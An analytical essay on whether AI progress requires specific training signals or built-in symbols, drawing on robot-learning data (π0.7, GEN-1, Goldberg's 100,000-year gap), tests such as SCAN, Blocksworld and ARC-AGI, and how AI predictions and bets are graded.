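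Like the kittens that rode on the carousel, V-JEPA 2 never chose an action during training. Unlike the kittens, it had recordings that included the robot arm's movements, so it could learn what each movement did. A machine can therefore learn the effects of actions from a record of actions it didn't choose, which is consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' finding about agents that learned by imitation how to experiment.

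### Manipulation learned from recorded movements

Most companies have relied on demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while software records the camera images and the position of every joint. The company Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year to train its first general model, π0, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*

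A later model, π0.5, was trained on only about 400 hours of data from the kind of mobile robot that Physical Intelligence tested. The company removed parts of the remaining training data to see what each contributed. On tasks like those in training, the model followed instructions 86% of the time with all the data, 74% without data from other types of robot, and 66% without recordings of stationary robots in many other homes. Removing pictures and text from the web made no difference. On these tasks, data from other robots could therefore make up for a shortage of data from the robot itself.

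Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a model that can fold laundry with a robot for which the company had no folding data. The model had learned folding from other robots. The Decoder reports that the robot, a two-armed industrial machine, folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, which matched that of experienced operators steering it through the task for the first time.

Generalist AI, another robotics company, has collected much more movement data. Its GEN-1 model, also released in April 2026, trained on half a million hours of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* describes the data as motion data captured from people. GEN-1 then needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports a 99% success rate on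 certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous model.

An earlier experiment helps explain why so little robot data was enough. For *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist AI gave several models the same 5.6 hours of task-specific data and varied how much pretraining they had received. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often on real robots, even though different people had collected the pretraining data and the task-specific data in different places.

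Generalist AI acknowledges that even a 99% success rate is too low for some jobs. A robot with that success rate on each task would complete 50 tasks in a row only about 60% of the time.

Other developers have moved much of their data collection away from robots. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with hand-held grippers in more than 1,700 settings, plus over 7,200 hours from robots in real homes. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained only on 50,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint and labelled with their hand movements. After further training on robot data, the model completed 92% of tasks in tidy test scenes and 69% in randomly varied scenes. These tests were simulated, so they are weaker evidence about handling real objects than the results from π0.7 and GEN-1.

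### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

The best-known forecast of a data shortage in robotics comes from Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and pictures used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he wrote, robots would need 100,000 years to have as much data as chatbots.

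We can check the first number. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes that an adult reads 300 words a minute and that a word is about 1.3 tokens. Someone who never stopped to sleep would then read about 205 million tokens a year, and 20 trillion tokens would take

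20,000,000,000,000 / 205,000,000 ≈ 97,600 years.

The figure is a sound measure of size, but it would give the waiting time only if people never collected data faster, and they already do. GEN-1's half a million hours of data come to 57 years, which would shrink the gap from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold within eight months of Goldberg's article. That comparison counts human movements as robot data, which Goldberg might not accept. But IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that one supplier, Scale AI, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data, or about 11 years, in one year.

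It is also unclear whether an hour of reading should count the same as an hour of robot data. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, who estimated that the datasets used to train models on both pictures and text are 10 to 100 times larger than his company's. If he was starting from π0's 10,000 hours, the target would be between 100,000 and a million hours, and GEN-1 is already in that range. But many robot recordings are repetitive. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 years of data by 2025, but all of it came from handling packages, and a general-purpose robot needs much more varied experience.

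### The reply from simulation and human video

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* offers a more optimistic calculation. Its author aims for two trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, and assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. One robot working without a break would need about 6,300 years. The author raises this to 70,000 years to allow for time when the robot learns nothing useful, then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video:

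70,000 / (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years.

The last two divisions reduce the time too much. If each year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, so the job would take about 3.3 years. Matching a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would take ten times as long. The author also acknowledges that the estimate fails if the hard part of robotics is the contact between a gripper and an object, which simulation and video may not teach well. Even so, a fleet of 1,000 robots would cut the time from millennia to decades at most, for roughly a billion dollars a year.

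Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, but his case centres on the contact involved in grasping. Grasping depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of surfaces, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He also doubts that YouTube's 35,000 years of video will help much, because nobody can accurately recover the three-dimensional movements of fingers from ordinary footage.

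The lack of finger-movement data in video is a smaller problem than it seems. V-JEPA 2 benefited from YouTube videos without recovering those movements, and Xiaomi's hand-held grippers record movements directly. Physical Intelligence also found in December 2025 that its models began to transfer skills from human video to robots as the models grew.

Simulation has a longer, though uneven, record in manipulation than Goldberg's account suggests. In 2019 OpenAI used a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, after training the network that moved the fingers entirely in simulation. It succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20% of the time with the hardest scrambles. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that by November 2026 researchers were using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. In *The End of Robot Learning and The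 Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with imitation on a huge scale followed by RL in simulation.

The robot hand shows that a machine can learn one difficult skill without practising on real objects, so the embodiment claim was wrong to treat such practice as essential for all dexterous manipulation. GEN-1 shows that a robot needs little data of its own if people have recorded enough movements elsewhere. However, the most reliable results on real robots have come from models trained on very large collections of recorded movements, and the claim that broad, dependable dexterity requires such recordings has not been disproved.

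Despite the 100,000-year figure, Goldberg expects general-purpose robots trained on data to arrive eventually, and disagrees mainly about when. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoid surgeons and butlers were more than ten years away. Until then, he wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that the robots can collect data while they work. Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators step in when they do.

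## Released models tested against the claim that reasoning needs built-in symbols

Advocates of built-in symbols argue that no amount of data will teach a neural network to reason reliably unless its designers also supply machinery for following rules. A symbol in this sense is a code that stands for something, like *x* in algebra. Rules for symbols work whatever the symbols stand for, so anyone who knows that *x* + *x* = 2*x* can apply it to a number they have never seen before.

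### John loves the girl

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity and based their case on it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. Someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a gap that native speakers never have.

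Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that sentences consist of reusable parts, and that thoughts must too. A program that stores "loves(John, girl)" can store "loves(girl, John)" with no further learning, because both use the same parts in different positions. In the networks they criticised, a single unit might stand for a whole thought, and the design would allow a network to have one of these thoughts without the other. Such a network could even draw a logical inference from some premises but not from others of the same form.

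They accepted that a network could be systematic by implementing a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits do, but they thought the symbols would then explain the reasoning and the network would be an engineering detail. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for supporters of networks, who either fail to explain systematic thought or explain it by implementing the symbols they wanted to replace. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument depends on networks having no structured representations, although researchers had already proposed many networks that do.

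The dilemma makes the original argument almost impossible to test on a machine, because its supporters can describe any successful network as an implementation of symbols. The testable claim is that training alone will not make a network systematic, so people have to build the symbols in.

### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, put this to the test with a toy language called SCAN. It has 13 words, which combine into 20,910 commands such as "jump left" and "walk around right twice", and each command corresponds to one exact sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then standard in machine translation, and held back different commands for each test. These are the best results from any network:

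| What the test commands required | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New mixtures of familiar pieces | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after learning it alone | 90.3% |
| Longer sequences of actions than in training | 20.8% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after learning it alone | 1.2% |

The networks had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump", but they failed on "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because their training included the same turning action combined with others, in commands such as "walk left".

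After training on eight combinations containing "jump", the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and after training on 32 it got 88.4%. On this evidence, a network could learn to use a new word but needed dozens of examples where a person needs none, which supports a claim about how much training data networks need. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

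Lake and Baroni had suggested two remedies. The first was to add structure to the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a network designed to process word order and word meaning separately did substantially better than other recurrent networks. The second was to train a network on many small learning problems governed by similar rules, so that it would learn how to learn them.

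Lake and Baroni tried that second remedy themselves and published the result in *Nature* in 2023. They used an ordinary transformer with no symbolic parts, but changed the meanings of the words from one training problem to the next. The network therefore couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to work out each word's meaning from a few examples, then combine it with the others. Its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%, but it still got all the longer sequences wrong.

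This refutes the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to pass the "jump" test. But people had to design training problems that rewarded recombination, so the training data supplied some of the structure that others had built into the network.

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a released model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, just 14 worked examples that showed how to split a command into simpler ones. The model scored at least 99% on every SCAN test, including the one with longer sequences. However, it wrote its answers in a shorthand like "JUMP" * 2, and a short program then expanded them into actions. SCAN had also been on the internet for years, so the model may have seen it in training.

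### Marcus's examples from GPT-2 and GPT-3

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has done much to turn the argument about symbols into a forecast about AI. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he wrote, "Symbols won't cut it on their own, and deep learning won't either." He wanted hybrids that used deep learning for perception and relied on symbols as a vital part of abstract reasoning. He accepted that a network could implement symbols, provided it had some mechanism for variables and for binding values to them, as when we let *y* = 5 in an equation.

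Marcus supported the forecast with a list of GPT-2's mistakes, published in January 2020. In one prompt, someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and the model placed the clothes "at my mom's house". In another, two of six frogs had left a log and three had joined, and the model gave the total as seventeen. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then tested GPT-3 with a story about a thirsty person who accidentally adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

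*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) repeats this example and concludes that GPT-3 cannot "reason about the most basic everyday phenomena". That was too strong even then, since GPT-3 had already answered most of PIQA's everyday physical questions correctly. The model was unreliable rather than incapable. Marcus's better evidence in 2022 came from a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A program built entirely from hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one.

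GPT-4 could answer everyday questions like these a year after the article appeared, and later models do so routinely. The published prompts are now a poor test because anyone training a model can find them online. But the improvement covers the whole class of question, and no model could have memorised every variation. If the mistakes of 2020 were evidence that such reasoning needs built-in symbols, the later successes must count as evidence against it.

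In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun argued that Marcus was mistaking obstacles that could be overcome for permanent limits. Both sides agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but they disagreed about whether people have to program that ability or a machine can learn it. Browning and LeCun think humans learned it through language and other shared practices. They also had a technical objection to hybrids, which combine neural networks with symbolic modules. The usual training method improves a network by small adjustments, so it has to calculate how a slight change in each part would affect the result. It cannot do this for a module that applies strict rules, because the module's output switches from one answer to another with nothing in between.

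Scientific American quotes one critic of hybrids, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Browning and LeCun were more cautious and thought researchers should use whatever works.

### Block-stacking under other names

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made a narrower claim that is easier to check. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues argued that standard language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They recommended having a model propose plans and a separate program check them.

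Their main test, Blocksworld, dates from the early years of AI. The solver has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, lifting one block at a time, and a program checks whether the plan works. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but replaces "pick up" and "unstack" with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". The names don't affect which moves are legal, so a system that follows the rules should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on having read about stacking blocks will do worse on the renamed one.

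GPT-3 solved almost none of the ordinary problems in 2022. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them but under 5% of the renamed ones, which is strong evidence that it relied on familiar wording. In September 2024, Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been trained with RL to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only about 24% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves.

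Kambhampati's group responded by putting o1 in a new category, "large reasoning models". This had some basis, since the original claim was about models that answer straight away. But o1 also produces its output one token at a time, and it differed mainly in having more training of a particular kind. Its results refute the claim that a language model needs an outside checker to plan at all, but not the claim that a checker makes planning dependable.

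In November 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a conventional planning program that won an international competition in 2008. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA. Renaming the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models.

Conventional planners still need far less computation. One solved every Blocksworld problem in the o1 study, taking about a quarter of a second on each, and any plan such a program returns is guaranteed to be correct. Built-in symbols are still the sensible choice for a task whose rules people can write down completely.

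### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wrote that the test "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique".

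That sentence concerned the methods of 2019. More generally, according to The Decoder, he thinks genuine intelligence needs both the pattern recognition of deep learning and the exact manipulation of symbols and rules. He proposes a system in which a network generates promising ideas and a program search works through them. A program search assembles small programs from operations such as "reflect" and "recolour", runs them on the example grids, and keeps those that reproduce every example.

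Language models did badly on ARC for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet and colleagues at ARC Prize, which runs the competition, have since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore to find out the rules and the goal. The table compares early scores with those of GPT-6.2 in November 2026, from ARC Prize's *Results*.

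| Test | Early score | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 100% |

The 24% comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which covers a contest with strict limits on computing power. The 0.43% comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. People can solve all the puzzles in the two newer tests.

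Chollet was right that bigger base models would not be enough. In March 2026, base models that had to answer without reasoning first still did poorly on the original test. Whether he was right about program search depends on what counts as program search. He guessed in 2024 that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described its predecessor o1 as "just" a language model trained with RL. Both descriptions could be true if RL taught the model to write out possible rules, try them, and discard those that failed. In that case, the model learned to search without anyone having to build the search in.

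Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a search program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for only $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. This is evidence against Sutton's suspicion that adding symbols is a mistake, at least when computing is scarce.

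### What a released model's score leaves open

Researchers who run a removal experiment know what they took away, but nobody outside OpenAI knows everything that went into o3 or GPT-6. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a high score which signals or structures produced it. A company could have generated millions of similar puzzles with a conventional program and trained the model on the solutions. The network would then have no built-in symbols, but it would have learned from a program that had them.

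Test questions can also leak into training data. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, which are meant for that purpose, though the test puzzles were different. In 2025 the organisers noticed Google's Gemini 3 using ARC's code for colours in its reasoning, although their prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the code. The model's training data had evidently included ARC material, though not necessarily the answers, so its score no longer measured how it handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

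A score may also combine many attempts. o3 produced 1,024 answers to each ARC puzzle in its higher-compute setting and six in its lower-compute setting. As with pass@*k* in mathematics, a system that can try a thousand times needs a much lower success rate on each try. Finally, a model may write a program and run it. The program follows strict rules that people built into the programming language, and Marcus bases his reply to the recent results on this point.

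### Do tools count as built-in symbols?

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argued that these models did well partly because they could call a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs. A network that writes code for a symbolic machine to execute is the kind of hybrid he had recommended since the 1990s.

He is right to call such a system a hybrid, and the tool does help. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 scored 98.4% on that year's AIME mathematics competition with a Python interpreter and 88.9% without one, so most of its ability didn't depend on the tool. The benefit was larger for weaker models. GPT-4's score on Blocksworld rose from about 35% to 82% when a separate program checked its plans and the model could revise them up to 15 times.

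At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language without symbolic tools. The year before, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry had together solved four of six with such tools. The claim that a finished system needs a symbolic module to reason at this level is therefore wrong, though the models could still have learned from symbolic tools during training.

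The published ARC-AGI-3 scores need more careful interpretation because they depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the result to the software, but the second harness supplied memory, not rules for solving puzzles. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. People playing the games kept their memories throughout, so 99.9% is arguably the fairer figure for comparing the model with them, while 62.7% is better for comparing it with earlier models.

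ARC Prize mentions code execution only in a separate set of runs, for which it gives no score. In those runs, the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. Tools had made a large difference earlier in the summer. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Tycho, a system that pairs a model with a program that simulates the game, scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026. The best general-purpose model that month scored about 30%, though on a different set of games. Within six weeks, GPT-6 had reached a level similar to Tycho's on the harder-to-leak set, apparently without running code.

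It invented a notation instead. Its notes for one game include the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a list of changes to coloured mechanisms in the order it planned to make them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world.

The notes support Marcus's long-held view that symbols are useful for reasoning, against those who dismissed symbols altogether. But ARC Prize says the model generated the notation itself, so the notes don't support the view that people have to build symbols in. Browning and LeCun predicted something close to this, that a network would learn to use symbols without having them programmed. However, OpenAI has not disclosed how the model works, as Marcus also complains.

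Writing things down also weakens an argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn made about memory. They argued that a classical computer can get more memory without changing its design, while a network needs more units, which changes the network. A language model can write notes and read them back, which gives it more memory with the same connections, up to the length of text it can process. Engineers built this loop of writing and reading, but it can store any text and contains no rules of reasoning.

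Marcus sometimes uses a much broader definition of a hybrid. In a 2022 Nautilus article, he counts AlphaGo as one because it used a conventional tree search alongside its networks. That description is reasonable, and it would also apply to AlphaGo Zero. But if any ordinary software around a network makes it a hybrid, every AI system is one and the claim rules nothing out. Browning and LeCun dismiss as "semantics" the question of whether a network's own code makes it a hybrid.

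Marcus's position has held up better on reliability. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus point to persistent difficulties with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models, and Marcus says the key question about GPT-6 is how robust its symbolic models are. Results on ARC's three tests give this worry some support. In November 2026 a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the first two, which use grid puzzles, but 2.55% on the third, which uses unfamiliar games, so its skill with the puzzles had carried over very little. The strongest models have closed that gap, but ARC's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in which people have to reason.

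## Surveys, bets and the selection of remembered cases

LeCun's prediction about the table and Marcus's predictions about reasoning are easy to check because both men made them in public. But the views of a few well-known people are a poor guide to what most researchers believed, and a list of famous predictions may contain more mistakes than a representative sample would.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

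The best evidence of how many researchers held requirement claims comes from a survey about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They answered in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For each statement, they said whether they agreed and then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

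Half of the specialists surveyed agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar, would be necessary to solve some important problems in NLP, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems. The view that built-in structure was required was therefore common among specialists.

Respondents were also divided over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power, with 51% saying it could. The figure rose to 67% for a model that also had images or data from sensors and motors, so about one respondent in six seems to have thought that a model needed such additional data to understand language.

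Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on the question of scale. Only 17% agreed that existing methods, with the computing and data that might become available this century, could solve practically any important NLP problem. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. They had also underestimated support for linguistic structure and for expert-designed assumptions, by 12 to 19 percentage points. Specialists misjudged their colleagues this badly at the time, so we should be wary of later recollections of what "everyone" in the field believed.

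These percentages are rough. The respondents made up about 5% of those who qualified, and 58% of them lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association. American respondents were more likely than European ones to think a text-only model could understand language (61% against 31%), so a more representative sample would probably have been more sceptical.

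It is also hard to say whether the half who thought linguistic structure was necessary were wrong. The statement concerned "some important real-world problems" without naming any, so a supporter can point to any problem that remains unsolved. A respondent who rejected the statement about scale might simply have expected someone to invent a better method, without claiming that any particular method was required.

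### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

Both sides of a bet must decide in advance what would count as being wrong. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. It could draw the things he named but often combined them wrongly, such as by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Fodor and Pylyshyn had illustrated the same skill, combining parts in the right relation, with "John loves the girl". Alexander expected a few months of research to fix the problem. A reader called Vitor replied that the task required "an actual internal world model" and that such systems lacked one.

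Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would produce ten pictures for each of five prompts, including "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Scott Alexander claimed victory based on pictures by Google's Imagen. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted the cat in a top hat, the llama with a bell on its tail and the farmer holding a red basketball as correct. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly over the llama, because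 the bell might have been a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
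| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the agreed judge |

Even with such specific terms, the score depended on the grader. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* counted four successes for Imagen 3, while Alexander counted three from similar pictures. In June 2025 the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, accepted all five of GPT-4o's results, though he had to make some allowance for the colour of the basketball. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms and claimed victory too early.

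Alexander was right that ordinary progress would solve the problem, but it took longer than he expected. After he withdrew his early claim, the first pictures he graded as a pass dated from December 2024, two and a half years after the bet. Forecasters on the site Metaculus were also too optimistic, collectively putting the chance that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder during 2023 at 90%. No model did.

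Vitor may still be right that the task requires a world model, because GPT-4o may have acquired one in training, much as Othello-GPT learned to track the board. But the result refutes the idea that a new kind of AI was needed for image generators to acquire whatever the task requires, at least for scenes of this difficulty.

### Grading a prediction by its original wording

Most predictions about AI come without agreed terms, so someone has to work out afterwards what they meant. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) suggest how to do this fairly. The grader first looks for a falsifiable statement, without making it stronger or weaker than its author intended, and then identifies the assumptions it depends on. Finally, the grader judges the statement by its original wording and ignores the author's later explanations.

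The first step can show that a claim is weaker than it looks. One argument they discuss proves that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This still allows for a machine that outperforms any person in every situation people actually meet, so it doesn't rule out a general AI. Gold's theorem has a similar weakness when used as an argument about how children learn language.

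Armstrong and colleagues' most useful case is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI research in a 1965 paper called "Alchemy and AI". Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, citing the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the unconscious processes people use to recognise objects. They call these predictions "astoundingly prescient". But Dreyfus also suggested that computers might be near their limit and that, in the long run, researchers should think about machines that were not digital. This came close to claiming that further progress required a different kind of machine, and digital computers have since done most of what he thought beyond them.

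Dreyfus later said he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues give this no weight, because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit. Dreyfus was right about which problems were hard but wrong to conclude that digital computers would not overcome them, and grading the paper as a whole would hide this difference. Several later critics, including Marcus, have a similar record.

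People also tend to grade their own predictions generously. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book of forecasts for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who rated the statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, likewise counts 16 of his own 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That count may be right, but an independent one would be better evidence.

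### Two histories of AI

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a general rule from 70 years of AI research. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method that makes better use of computing eventually overtakes theirs. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing, which gives methods that improve with more computing an advantage that hand-built knowledge cannot match.

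He gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, programs using search and self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later did better still. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

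These examples are good evidence against claims that a system needs built-in knowledge, but much weaker evidence against claims that it needs a particular training signal. The networks that took over computer vision in 2012 outperformed systems with more built-in knowledge, but they learned from ImageNet's human labels. Sutton also chose four cases that fit his rule and left out those that might not, such as the conventional planners that still solve block-stacking problems faster and more reliably than language models. Since his rule concerns the long run, a supporter can always reply that a hand-built method survives only because not enough computing has yet been applied to the problem.

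*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) presents a history in which the optimists are repeatedly wrong. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after such promises failed. More recently, several companies promised self-driving cars by 2020.

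Mitchell blames some of this optimism on mistakes in reasoning. One is treating each success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Another is naming a test after the skill it is meant to measure. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have found a shortcut that works only on that test, but the name can lead people to conclude that the program comprehends what it reads.

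Her warning applies to many claims that a capability has appeared without some signal, because a removal experiment is only as reliable as its test for the capability. A missed deadline does not show that an ingredient was missing. Cars failed to drive themselves everywhere by 2020, but that is little evidence of whether they needed human demonstrations, more computing or just more time. Experts have also underestimated progress. Most were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

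Sutton and Mitchell can both be right. A capability may arrive later than optimists promised and still arrive without the ingredient pessimists thought essential, as in Alexander's bet. They also agree about the expert systems of the 1980s, which consisted of rules written by specialists. Mitchell describes how these systems broke down in new situations because the rules left out common sense. Their breakdown was a failure of both AI optimism and built-in knowledge.

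### Failures are easier to remember

A system that succeeds without a supposedly essential training signal makes news, as AlphaGo Zero did in *Nature* and on front pages. There is nothing to report when a claim that a signal is required holds up for another year, and researchers who try and fail to do without the signal often publish nothing. Refuted claims are therefore likely to be over-represented among those people remember.

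Suppose researchers make 100 requirement claims, of which 50 fail and 50 hold. If people remember 60% of the failures but only 20% of the others, they will remember 30 failures and 10 claims that held. Three-quarters of the claims they remember will be failures, although the true share is half. More generally, if a share *f* of claims fail and people are *r* times as likely to remember a failure, the share of failures among remembered claims is

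*rf* / (*rf* + 1 − *f*).

The formula can also be used to estimate the true failure rate from the famous cases. If nine out of ten famous claims had failed and *r* were 3, the true failure rate would be 75%. If *r* were 9, it would be 50%. Nobody has measured *r* for requirement claims, so we can't use a list of famous failures to estimate how likely the next claim is to fail. Individual refutations don't depend on *r*. For example, AlphaGo Zero refuted the claim that superhuman Go requires human games, regardless of how many other claims people have forgotten.

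Mitchell's history has the same problem. People remember promises with a dramatic deadline, such as a million self-driving cars within a year, better than modest forecasts that came true.

One way to avoid relying on remembered cases is to list the claims before knowing how they turn out, or at least to search for them systematically. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, which two researchers had compiled by searching the online literature. A better method is to write the questions in advance. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, and by June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer (Open Philanthropy 2023). No comparable list seems to exist for claims that an AI capability requires a particular training signal.

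### Claims that are still open

The 42 Metaculus questions without a clear answer illustrate a second problem, which is that an open claim shouldn't be counted as correct when a system may refute it next month. Vitor's side of the bet looked sound in January 2024, but 17 months later he had lost. Waiting can never confirm a claim that no system will ever do something, so its defenders can only point out that no system has done it yet.

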